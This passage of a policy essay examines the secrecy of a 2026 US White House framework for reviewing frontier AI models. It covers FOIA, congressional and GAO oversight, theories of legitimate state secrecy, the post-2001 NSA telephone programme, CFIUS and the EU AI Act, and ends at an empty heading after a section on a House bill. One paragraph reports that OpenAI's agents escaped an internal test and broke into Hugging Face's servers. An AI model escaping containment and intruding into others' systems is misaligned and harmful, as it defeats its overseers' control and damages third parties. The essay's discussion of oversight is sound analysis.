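The administration has given few reasons for keeping the framework secret. When the White House first refused to release it, Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or did not want outside researchers' views. ONCD's claims in October were broader but brief.

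Officials have good reason to hide the partners' names for a while, because attackers who knew which companies had early access to a powerful model would know where to try to steal it. The case for hiding the procedure is weaker. Publishing it might help a developer keep a model just below the threshold, but the large developers are best placed to do that, and officials have already told them the rules.

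Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups made the main public argument for release in a September 9 letter to Trump. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that a government with first access to these models and the power to restrict them owes the public an explanation of its standards and process. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. They also said Congress needs the text to write good legislation.

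The groups asked for the framework's "standards", which could be read to include the classified threshold. Protect Democracy was clearer, saying it wanted only the procedure, the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing them, not the benchmarks or thresholds.

Protect Democracy also makes a safety argument. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Researchers working on the problem still cannot tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of behaviour. They may be duplicating the government's work, or relying on checks that officials don't make. This is a strong argument for publishing a list of the risks the review covers,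 which officials could do without releasing the whole document.

### Other ways to get records

Outsiders have learned more from companies' lawsuits than from FOIA. Anthropic's case in California revealed the Pentagon's internal memorandum, the history of the contract talks and details of the military version of Claude, because the judge needed them to decide the case. But this happens only when a company sues the government, and most have good reasons not to.

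Whether FOIA applies also depends on which office holds a record. ONCD counts as an agency and proposed its own FOIA rules in March 2026. The National Security Council is not an agency under FOIA because its staff mainly advise the president. If the White House moved the review there, it could refuse requests for the council's records without claiming an exemption. FOIA does not cover companies either, so it would not apply to the audit reports due under the Accord unless an agency obtained them.

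### What Congress can demand

Members of Congress can demand information that the public cannot, but most of these powers belong to the majority party. On August 3, five Democratic senators, who were in the minority, sent nine questions to six officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which agencies decide whether a model is too risky, what law those agencies rely on, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials record the changes they tell companies to make to a model, including changes they request informally. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No reply appears to be public.

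Their questions suggest that Congress had been told little. One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. If he had been fully briefed, he would not have needed to ask which agencies were responsible, though he might have asked publicly to get the answer on the record. The senators also wrote that the security concern behind the June export controls was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards), but they did not say who had described it that way.

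By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. It is unclear whether the NSA's tests of a commercial model count, since the agency also does defensive work. If the tests do count, committee members could learn a lot about them but could not freely repeat it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, noted that Trump did not require an unclassified summary for Congress as a whole.

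The executive branch can ignore a letter from a member of Congress. In 2017 the Justice Department took the position that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee grants it. A committee with the majority's support can hold a hearing, and even one answer can be useful. For example, Kessler admitted in a House hearing that the export order against Anthropic had not gone through interagency review.

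Committees can also issue subpoenas, but enforcement is slow if the administration resists. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. A committee might do better to subpoena the AI companies, which received the 28 partner messages and perhaps notes or copies of the framework.

The executive branch could try to stop a developer from giving documents to Congress. In 1976 the Justice Department sued AT&T to prevent it from giving a House subcommittee the government's requests for wiretaps. The appeals court declined to rule for either side, pushed them to negotiate, and eventually set out a way for the subcommittee's staff to inspect some of the material. A company's promise of secrecy is therefore unlikely to defeat a subpoena by itself, though a lawsuit could delay the documents for much of a Congress's two-year term.

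The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, may be better suited to the job. Hickok observes that Trump's order gives the GAO no role, but a congressional committee can ask it for an audit even so. Its auditors could count the models reviewed, measure the delays, and check whether officials treated similar developers alike. They could publish the totals without naming any customers.

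The GAO has tried and failed to get similar records before. In 2001 it asked for the names of people who had met Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which consulted industry in private. It sued, but a judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the head of the GAO had no legal standing. Congress confirmed in 2017 that the GAO can sue agencies for records. The GAO still has much weaker access to intelligence work, so the NSA's part of the review could remain closed to it.

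Congress could also ban any spending on the review until its committees have the text. The agencies run the review with their existing funds, so there is no separate budget to cancel. Trump could veto the ban, but legislators often attach such conditions to bills that keep the government open, so a veto would risk a shutdown that hurts both sides.

Members of Congress could also use the renewal of the 2015 information-sharing act as leverage. A senior official admitted in July that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, and in August the Senate voted to extend the act only until December 11. Members could demand to see the clearinghouse's terms in return for a longer extension. If the talks failed and the act lapsed, however, companies would lose legal protection for sharing ordinary threat warnings unrelated to AI.

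### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which subpoenas to issue. So far they have published only general promises of wide oversight. Investigators will have to decide how much time to spend on AI rather than other subjects. Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?* lists questions they might pursue about deportation flights, television licences and the FTC's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. Trump has replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller, one of his closest advisers, which Law Street Media took as an early sign that he did not want to make deals.

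A committee could most easily start with the nine questions from August, because they are already written and it could subpoena the answers. The Pentagon's contracts are another likely subject. In March the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published a letter in which senators attacked the department's insistence on "any lawful use" for creating legal uncertainty for American companies. A committee could ask for the terms that Google and xAI accepted.

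Republicans may help make some of this information public. Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's party, asked in June for CAISI to be allowed to publish its research.

### State governments and the British Parliament

The federal review affects state legislators, but they have no special right to see its rules. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the framework, and it lists a supporting declaration from Senator Josh Becker. A state can file a FOIA request like anyone else, and would presumably get the same answer.

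States have more influence over companies. A state regulator can ask a developer for the briefing it gave another regulator, and may be able to insist if the company needs its approval for something. The developer could not hand over classified material, and its agreement with the federal government might bar it from sharing other information too. The state's public-records law would apply to anything the developer did provide, which could make a cautious company reluctant to provide much.

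British officials have also been reluctant to talk about the American review. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the UK did not respond and the European Union declined to comment (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Members of Parliament can put written questions to ministers, but ministers can cite security or commercial sensitivity, as Narayan did in January. Byrne learned more from UK AISI, whose director told him in a letter that it had access to GPT-6 Astra but not to Mythos 5.1.

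The British public can use the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies to the department that runs UK AISI. When officials withhold information on grounds of national security or commercial harm, they usually have to weigh the public interest in disclosure, and an independent commissioner can review their decision. American judges do not generally weigh the public interest under the four exemptions ONCD has claimed. But the British act gives stronger protection to information that a company supplied in confidence, and this protection could cover much of what developers tell UK AISI.

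The House of Commons can go further by voting to order ministers to produce papers. In December 2018 it held the government in contempt for withholding the full legal advice on Brexit, and ministers published the advice the next day. That government had no majority of its own. A government with a comfortable majority can usually defeat such a motion.

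## When is a secret agreement between a government and a company legitimate?

Secrecy alone doesn't make an agreement illegitimate. Most voters want their government to hide the names of its spies and the weak points in its defences, and the political theorist Rahul Sagar points out in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that democracies have chosen to allow such secrets for their own protection. Publishing an agreement wouldn't settle whether it is legitimate, either. If a judge ordered the White House to release the 2026 review framework, people could still disagree about whether officials and developers had any right to arrange it in private.

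Some of the most useful theory comes from debates about the European Union, where officials make important decisions at some distance from voters. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work for them. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt 2019) gives five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. In the AI arrangements, a presidential election is an input and a repaired security flaw is an output, but most of the secrecy concerns the process between them.

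### The case that the executive confers legitimacy

Hegseth's argument against Anthropic, that voters chose the president and nobody elected the companies' executives, also applies to testing. If someone has to decide whether a model that can break into hospital networks goes on sale, the president has a better claim than the executives. But voters pick a president on many subjects at once, and in 2024 they had little reason to expect Trump to review AI models. His party's platform had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which included reporting duties for developers.

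Supporters can reply that authority doesn't depend on voters approving each decision. People generally accept a lawful order because of who gave it, whatever they think of its contents. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches secret government through this feature, which its abstract calls the "content-independent character" of authority. Few people read the regulations that bind them, so perhaps they don't need to read the framework either. The reply has some force, but it works only if the official had the power he used. To check that, outsiders need to know at least what kind of power it was.

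The executive also answers to courts and voters. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that courts can restrain it, but she could rule only because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued. When a company and an agency agree, neither brings a case, so courts are a better check on disputes between them than on their deals. Elections are also an imperfect check. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can punish only his party, and Sagar notes that they may have to choose between removing an incumbent and keeping the party they prefer in office.

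Officials know things that companies don't, such as which flaws foreign spies are already exploiting. This is a good reason to have government specialists test models, but a weaker reason to let them decide everything that follows. The NSA may be able to use classified knowledge to estimate how likely an attack is, but that knowledge can't settle whether a large bank or a rural hospital should get a powerful model first, because that is partly a judgement about whose safety matters most.

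The last argument is speed, and it was a strong one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department could stop access to Fable 5 in a day and Congress would have needed months. But the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity does not make executive secrecy legitimate. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2026) explains that a government that breaks the usual limits on its power in an emergency still needs a principle that permits it to do so. Urgency may also explain why Trump did not wait for Congress in June, but it was a weaker reason for officials to still be withholding the framework in December, when it was four months old.

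These arguments are good reasons to let the executive act, and sometimes to let it act first, but they are much weaker reasons to keep the rules it acts under secret.

### The case against

Sagar observes that elections, public opinion and public debate all depend on information. In November 2026 Americans voted in congressional elections without being able to read the framework or find out which models had gone through it. They therefore had little basis for judging whether the review was too harsh or too lenient.

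A fair election can't make up for corrupt, biased or incompetent practices in government. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2012) argues that such practices damage more than the process itself, because they "throw not just throughput but also input and output into question". If officials favoured one developer in a review, for example, the president's election would not excuse it, and the public would have reason to doubt the safety findings too. Outsiders who can't see the process can't rule out such favouritism.

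An agreement also lets each party blame the other. If a reviewed model later helped someone attack a power grid, the developer could say that the government had examined it, and officials could say that the review was voluntary and the release was the company's decision. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale, when outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or the White House had kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. If Anthropic had not been dealing with the US government, outsiders would at least have known to ask Anthropic for an explanation.

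Finally, secret rules let officials reward and punish companies without anyone noticing. A developer that waits 30 days for a decision may never learn that its rival waited five, a difference it could question if the rules were published. This can happen without corruption, since officials may find it easier to deal with companies they already know. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes Protect Democracy's complaint, which calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

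No public evidence shows that officials have used the framework in this way. That is only mildly reassuring, because the government has withheld the records that might show it. Lin did find that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, but Hegseth had made his threats and ban public, and a quiet delay in a review would have been much harder to prove.

### Approving a secret without knowing it

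In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed the central difficulty that officials can't ask the public to approve a secret without revealing it. He compared this to the Heisenberg uncertainty principle, under which measuring one property of a particle disturbs another.

Thompson's solution was to let the public decide whether to allow the secrecy without seeing the secret details. A city can openly debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing a list of the cars. Thompson called this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, he also required that the secrecy be necessary. In earlier work with Amy Gutmann, he had argued that citizens should be able to review the details after officials have carried out the policy.

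By this standard, the secrecy around the 2026 review is only partly defensible. Trump announced in his order that officials would classify the test of cyber ability and keep developers' information confidential, so the public could argue about both in advance, although no legislature voted on them. He did not announce that the procedure itself would be secret. Officials added that later, before anyone outside the executive could object.

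In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen places government secrets on a scale from shallow to deep. A secret is shallow if people know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they have no idea that there is anything to ask about. Where a secret falls between these extremes depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. Timing matters because people who hear of a policy only after officials have carried it out cannot influence it.

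Pozen thinks deep secrets are very hard to defend in a democracy. Voters can agree to let officials keep certain kinds of secrets, but they can't meaningfully agree to something they can't imagine. He compares a public decision to allow deep secrets to "a vote to give up the right to vote".

The text of the 2026 review framework is a shallow secret, since the public knows it exists. But as Pozen warns, how deep a secret is depends on how one describes it. In September the public knew that the government was reviewing models, but ONCD's request to keep new models from UK AISI was a fairly deep secret, which almost nobody knew about until unnamed officials told reporters. There may be others like it, and requesters are unlikely to find them through FOIA, because they have to describe the records they want.

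Pozen also asks what sorts of people know a secret. He suggests that telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a secret CIA plan could change what happens, because lawyers have different duties from spies. Officials did tell outsiders about the framework, but those outsiders were AI companies, which want quick approval and have reasons not to annoy the people who grant it. Telling a single congressional committee would probably have brought more scrutiny than telling many company lawyers.

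A shallow secret, one that people know exists, can still conceal something unlawful. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon thinks scholars have not taken this problem seriously enough. People can ask about a secret they know exists, but officials can still refuse to answer.

### Can anyone check what they are shown?

Sagar doubts that oversight can solve the problem. Judging how much harm a disclosure would do requires information that normally only the executive has. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Officials who must give reasons for secrecy can keep them very general by claiming that a precise reason would itself reveal too much.

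Judges and legislators can't easily solve this problem. American judges have repeatedly deferred to officials' predictions of harm because they say they lack the expertise to make their own. According to *Rahul Sagar's Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner*, Sagar approves of this caution in his later book, partly because courts that worked in secret could lose their reputation for neutrality. A legislative committee that meets in secret has to decide by majority what to reveal. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while one from the other party may use secrets to damage him. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar thinks that showing everything to a small group of trusted legislators would only shift the suspicion to them.

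He concludes that in practice democracies depend heavily on leaks. Relying on them is uncomfortable because a leak may break the law or reveal too much, and it happens only if someone inside is willing to take the risk.

Sagar may underestimate how much oversight can achieve, though he has shown that it can't give the public certainty. One of his examples was the total budget of the US intelligence agencies, which officials had refused to reveal for decades, except for two years in the 1990s. In July 2007, the year his article appeared, Congress passed a law requiring publication of the figure, and that October the government released it as $43.5 billion. Congress had taken this one judgement about harm away from the executive, and the agencies continued to operate.

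AI testing is also better suited to outside review than most intelligence work. Only a few government agencies can judge whether exposing a spy would be dangerous, but academics, nonprofit evaluators and UK AISI all know how to test a model. A reviewer could ask them whether publishing a procedure would help an attacker. Partisanship is a harder problem. A reviewer whom the president or the developers could dismiss would not solve it, nor would one that owed its position entirely to the president's opponents.

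### A six-part test

These theories suggest six questions to ask about any confidential arrangement between a government and a company.

- Authority: did a legislature give officials the power they are using?
- Known existence: does the public know about the arrangement?
- Published rules: can outsiders read the procedure, even if some details stay secret?
- Independent reviewer: does someone who owes nothing to either party see the secret part?
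- Time limit: will the secrecy end on a set date unless somebody justifies extending it?
- Remedy: can a person whom the arrangement harms get a decision changed, or receive compensation?

The question about authority draws on Scharpf's idea of input legitimacy and Thompson's view that citizens should grant authority openly. The question about known existence comes from Pozen. Thompson and Schmidt support published rules. *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article, does too, and its proposed reforms include allowing no secrets about the scope of secret law and governing it by public rules. The last three questions respond to Sagar. A reviewer needs access that officials can't withdraw. Setting a disclosure date in advance keeps officials who made a mistake from deciding when the public learns of it. A remedy gives the review some effect. Thompson's requirement of necessity has no separate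 question because checking it is the reviewer's main job.

| | Public pledge (the Accord) | Testing agreement (CAISI) | The 2026 review framework | Classified contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Little needed | A general statute on measurement and standards | Unclear; Trump named no statute | Clear for buying; few statutory limits on use |
| Known existence | Yes | Yes, though most individual tests are not announced | Yes, though not every review | Sometimes |
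| Published rules | Yes, but vague | A summary only | No | Procurement rules, but seldom the permitted uses |
| Independent reviewer | An auditor that each company hires | Congress and federal auditors could do it | None known | Inspectors general and committees, if they look |
| Time limit | None for audit reports | None published | 30 days for access; none known for the secrecy | Declassification dates, often many years away |
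| Remedy | Consumer-protection law, if a company misleads | The developer can withdraw; outsiders have little recourse | A developer could sue; others would struggle | The supplier can sue; people affected may never find out |

How fully an arrangement must meet the six criteria depends on what it does to people who never agreed to it, so counting the criteria it meets isn't enough to judge it. The Accord does fairly well because it gives the government no new power over anyone. The gaps in CAISI's agreements matter little as long as a developer can decline a test and nobody can block a release because of one, but they would matter a great deal if officials began using the results to do so.

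The classified contract has the firmest authority and some of the least visible terms. The 2026 review framework has the weakest claim to legitimacy, mainly because it affects competitors, customers and foreign governments as well as the developers that take part. It would also be the easiest to improve, because publishing the procedure would resolve one question immediately and let outsiders see whether the framework already provides for a reviewer or an appeal.

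### The telephone companies after 2001

The United States had a long dispute over a secret arrangement between an executive agency, the NSA, and large telephone companies. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order if it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required an order from a special court for such interception. The telephone companies, whose networks carried the calls, helped the NSA.

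Officials regularly sent the companies letters to reassure them. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, every letter stated that the president had authorised the work, and all but one stated that the attorney general had found it lawful. The exception, sent in 2004 after the Justice Department's leaders had refused to certify part of the programme, cited the president's own counsel instead. A company reading that letter had no way to learn about the dispute.

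FISA already allowed officials to start listening in an emergency and ask the court afterwards, and in December 2001 Congress extended the deadline for asking from 24 hours to 72. The government still gave the need for speed as one of its main defences. The administration wanted more flexibility than FISA allowed and could have asked Congress for it openly, but for several years it did not.

The few people outside the executive who knew about the programme could do little. The surveillance court's presiding judge learned of it in early 2002 but had no case in which to rule on it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 but was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and kept a sealed copy of the letter. Sagar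 worries about situations very like this one, and also notes that most members of the committee first heard of the programme from the press.

The New York Times revealed the surveillance on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for a year at the White House's request. Voters had re-elected Bush in the meantime without knowing about it. Bush confirmed the programme the next day, and the Times soon reported that companies had helped. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then came forward with documents about a locked room in San Francisco where he said equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. By the middle of 2006, customers had filed dozens of lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and others.

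In those lawsuits, the companies and the government shielded each other from scrutiny, much as critics of secret agreements fear. The government claimed that the companies' role was a state secret, so the companies could neither admit to helping nor defend what they had done. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that the surveillance had been "extremely helpful in protecting America", but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. Sagar cites this to show how officials can win an argument with evidence that nobody else may see. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that many of the intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble naming specific cases in which the programme had contributed to a success.

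One company, Qwest, apparently refused to take part. Its former head, Joseph Nacchio, said it had turned down an NSA request because he thought the request was illegal, and that the agency had then denied Qwest contracts. He made the second claim while defending himself against insider-trading charges, and a jury convicted him, so the claim is weak evidence. But nobody could easily show whether he was right, because the dealings were secret.

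In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, by 293 to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. It let the government target foreigners abroad for surveillance, with help from American companies, without a court order for each person. The surveillance court would approve the general procedures every year, and the authority would expire at the end of 2012 unless Congress renewed it. Pozen notes that the act also required the attorney general to give four congressional committees any court decision that significantly interpreted the law.

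The act also granted the companies immunity. A judge had to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified either that the company had not helped with the surveillance or that it had acted on a written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and approved by the president. If the attorney general thought disclosure would harm national security, the judge could not reveal which one he had certified. Judge Vaughn Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Customers therefore lost their lawsuits without learning whether their own telephone company had taken part.

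### Does later approval cure an earlier lack of it?

For the future, it largely does. The 2001 programme failed nearly every part of the six-part test. After 2008 the government had a public statute and a court that reviewed its procedures, and because the statute had an expiry date, Congress had to vote again to renew the power. People still disagree strongly about whether the new law allowed too much, but they could read it and lobby against it.

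Later approval is much less convincing as a judgement on whether the earlier conduct was legitimate. Congress did not declare that Bush's programme had been lawful. It even restated that officials had to follow the surveillance statutes, which was hard to reconcile with what they had done. Yet the immunity ended the lawsuits most likely to produce a ruling, and appeals courts disposed of the main cases against the government without deciding whether the programme was lawful. A later law also could not give voters back the chance to consider the programme in the 2004 election.

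There was a fair argument for immunity. During a national emergency, the officials responsible for the law had given the companies written assurances that the companies could not check. If companies had to pay damages for trusting such assurances, they might refuse the next urgent request, even if it was lawful. But a firm that expects Congress to protect it has less reason to ask whether a request is legal, and a firm that refuses may lose business and gain nothing in return. Congress could have reduced this problem by limiting the damages the companies owed and letting the lawsuits continue.

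Approval also means little if the people giving it don't know what they are approving. Opponents of the 2008 act complained that most senators had never been briefed on what the companies had done. A federal appeals court in New York later made a similar point in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a case about a different programme, in which the NSA collected records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had exposed the programme in 2013. The government argued that Congress had approved the collection by renewing the statute officials relied on. The court disagreed, because many members of Congress, and the whole public, had not known how officials were interpreting the statute.

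The same reasoning applies to AI. If Congress authorised the 2026 review framework after reading it, officials would have a sound basis for future reviews. If members voted for a general statute on AI testing without seeing the seven-page framework, they would not have approved its terms. Neither vote would show whether officials had treated OpenAI or Anthropic properly in the summer of 2026. Finding that out would take an inquiry with access to the correspondence.

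### Is a flawed check better than none?

If the executive withdrew altogether, the developer would decide alone when to release a model, except in the few places with a relevant law. The developer has billions of dollars riding on an early release and may know less about foreign attackers than the NSA does. On this view, the real alternative to a secret review is a meeting of company executives that is at least as private, while critics compare secret reviews with an ideal statute that doesn't exist. A tester can also protect the public by persuading a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, which matters more on this view than whether the review satisfies a theory of legitimacy.

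This is a good objection, and it justifies a lot of what CAISI and UK AISI do. OpenAI and Anthropic have said government testing led them to improve their security. It would be foolish to give up this testing because the text of an agreement is unpublished.

Officials who run a review under a secret agreement could usually run the same review, with the same classified test, under a published procedure. Someone who defends the secrecy therefore has to explain what it adds beyond the benefits of the review itself.

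A flawed check can also leave the public worse off. Customers may trust a model more because they believe the government has approved it, although the 2026 review focuses on hacking and may not have covered the danger they worry about. A company sued over a harmful release could try to use a government review as evidence that it had been careful. One check can displace another. When the White House asked to go first, UK AISI, which publishes more than CAISI, temporarily lost early access to at least one model.

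Legitimacy also depends on which power officials are using. Bad advice does little harm if a developer can ignore it, and the developer still has to answer for the release. But when officials can secretly delay a product or choose its first customers, their mistakes harm companies and people who may never learn that anyone made a decision. Once officials are deciding rather than advising, they must show more than that they did better than the company would have done alone.

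## How could a legislature authorise and check confidential arrangements?

Congress has already passed a law governing confidential agreements between officials and companies. Under it, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and negotiates security terms that mostly stay confidential. The law sets the committee's powers and deadlines and lists the members of Congress it must inform.

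CFIUS began much as CAISI did, without a statute. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. In 1988 Congress gave presidents the power to block foreign takeovers, but it did not put the committee itself into law until 2007. It expanded the process in 2018.

### One review, from notice to agreement

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The two companies notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States of the deal. The Treasury secretary chairs the committee, and other departments and White House offices also vote. The committee has 45 days for a first review, during which the intelligence agencies assess the threat. If concerns remain, it has another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can then clear the deal, negotiate terms that reduce the risk, or send the case to the president,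 who has 15 days to decide.

The committee warned the companies in August 2024 that the purchase could harm the supply of American steel. In September they withdrew their notice and filed again, which restarted the review period. The committee's members could not agree, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April. In June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters.

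The full agreement does not appear to be public. But when the committee closes a case, it must certify the result to the leaders of both parties in Congress and the senior members of the relevant congressional committees. They can then ask for a briefing on the case, or on whether a company is keeping its agreement. This right extends to the minority party, whereas the five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration about AI reviews in August 2026 had no such right.

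The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to what companies file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but Congress can still see it. The public gets an annual report with counts, which for 2023 listed 233 full notices, 128 of which went to an investigation. Companies can also be penalised for breaking their agreements with the committee. In 2024 it announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking an agreement it signed in 2018 to merge with Sprint.

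Courts have a small part. They cannot overturn a president's decision that a deal threatens national security, but they can require a fair procedure. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a navy site in Oregon, and in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

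The steel case also shows that a statute can't keep politics out of the decisions made under it. Two presidents reached opposite decisions on much the same deal, and the first decided after an election campaign in which both parties' candidates had opposed it. But the law did let outsiders follow most of the steps and see who had made each decision.

### What would carry over to AI models?

The reporting rules would apply to AI developers almost unchanged, because they don't depend on the type of company under review. Congress could let officials keep a developer's technical information secret but require them to certify each completed review to members of both parties and publish yearly totals.

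The CFIUS deadlines would need to be adapted, because a full case can take 105 days without extensions, which is a long time for an AI model. Models can also gain new abilities after release, when developers update them or somebody connects them to better software. An AI statute would therefore have to define which changes require a new review. Otherwise, developers could release a modest model and improve it afterwards without another review.

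CFIUS also rewards companies for reporting their deals. Once it clears a deal, the government generally cannot reopen the case unless the companies gave false information or broke their agreement. An unreported deal stays open to review for years. A similar promise would attract AI developers, but it would be dangerous because users often discover what a model can do only after release. A narrower promise might work. Officials could not punish a developer for releasing a reviewed model, but they could still act on new evidence.

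The largest difference from reviewing foreign buyers is that an AI review would restrict American companies selling their own products to Americans, and might also restrict speech. Congress gave presidents broad power over foreign buyers partly because foreign ownership is itself the concern. For an AI review, courts would probably expect a clearer standard than "national security", and there would be less justification for excluding judicial review.

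### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers whether or not they sign an agreement. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Those duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained its main powers to enforce them a year later:

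- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, use independent experts, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

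Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission can therefore keep a developer's information secret, while the rules for obtaining it are public. A formal demand for information must state its legal basis and purpose. A similar requirement would have answered one of the main questions about the American review.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation under these powers. The powers had been in force for only four months, and the Commission could have requested information without publicising it. Models on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

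Much of the system still depends on cooperation. The Commission helped to produce a voluntary code of practice in 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta publicly refused to sign, but its duties under the act still applied. A developer that declines the American review has no such federal duties.

The European approach has two large gaps. It excludes AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not apply to contracts like the Pentagon's. It also covers only models on the European market, so it would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1.

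### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

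Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day it is deployed, and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days, which the Accord does not require.

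The largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safety measures are good enough, a harder question than whether they follow their own rules. The body would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw them. FOIA would not cover the full reports, but the developer would have to publish a redacted version and justify the redactions.

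The bill would let a developer delay its public report if it supplies a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons and sends the report to the Commerce Department. The delay would end when the developer first released the model without such terms. A model built only for classified work might never be released that way, so its report might never be made public.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The table compares this procedure with the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 in June, assuming the secretary had served an order under the bill on the same day.

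| Date in 2026 | Under the FRONTIER Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The secretary serves a provisional order stating its basis and the conditions for lifting it | The department sends Anthropic a private letter |
| June 15 | Four congressional committees must have the order and its basis | No notice to Congress is publicly known |
| June 16 | No public notice is due | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
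| June 22 | Last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing | No hearing is publicly known |
| June 30 | The order remains unless the secretary lifts it | The department ends the controls |
| July 27 | The order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one | The controls have already ended |

This is much better than a private letter, but it has some odd gaps. The secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that lapsed, so a model could disappear for 45 days without any official explanation to the public. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. The four committees are the two judiciary committees and the two that oversee commerce. The list omits the intelligence committees, which would be better able to question any evidence that came from the NSA.

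The bill would also bar any federal official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and would let a developer sue if one tried. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a release, so OpenAI might have been able to use it to challenge pressure to limit GPT-5.6. But the clause depends on the reason officials give, so they could cite ordinary cybersecurity or foreigners' access to technology and claim that it did not apply.

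The bill would not authorise ONCD's seven-page 2026 review framework, require its publication or set rules for choosing trusted partners.

### Other proposals in Congress

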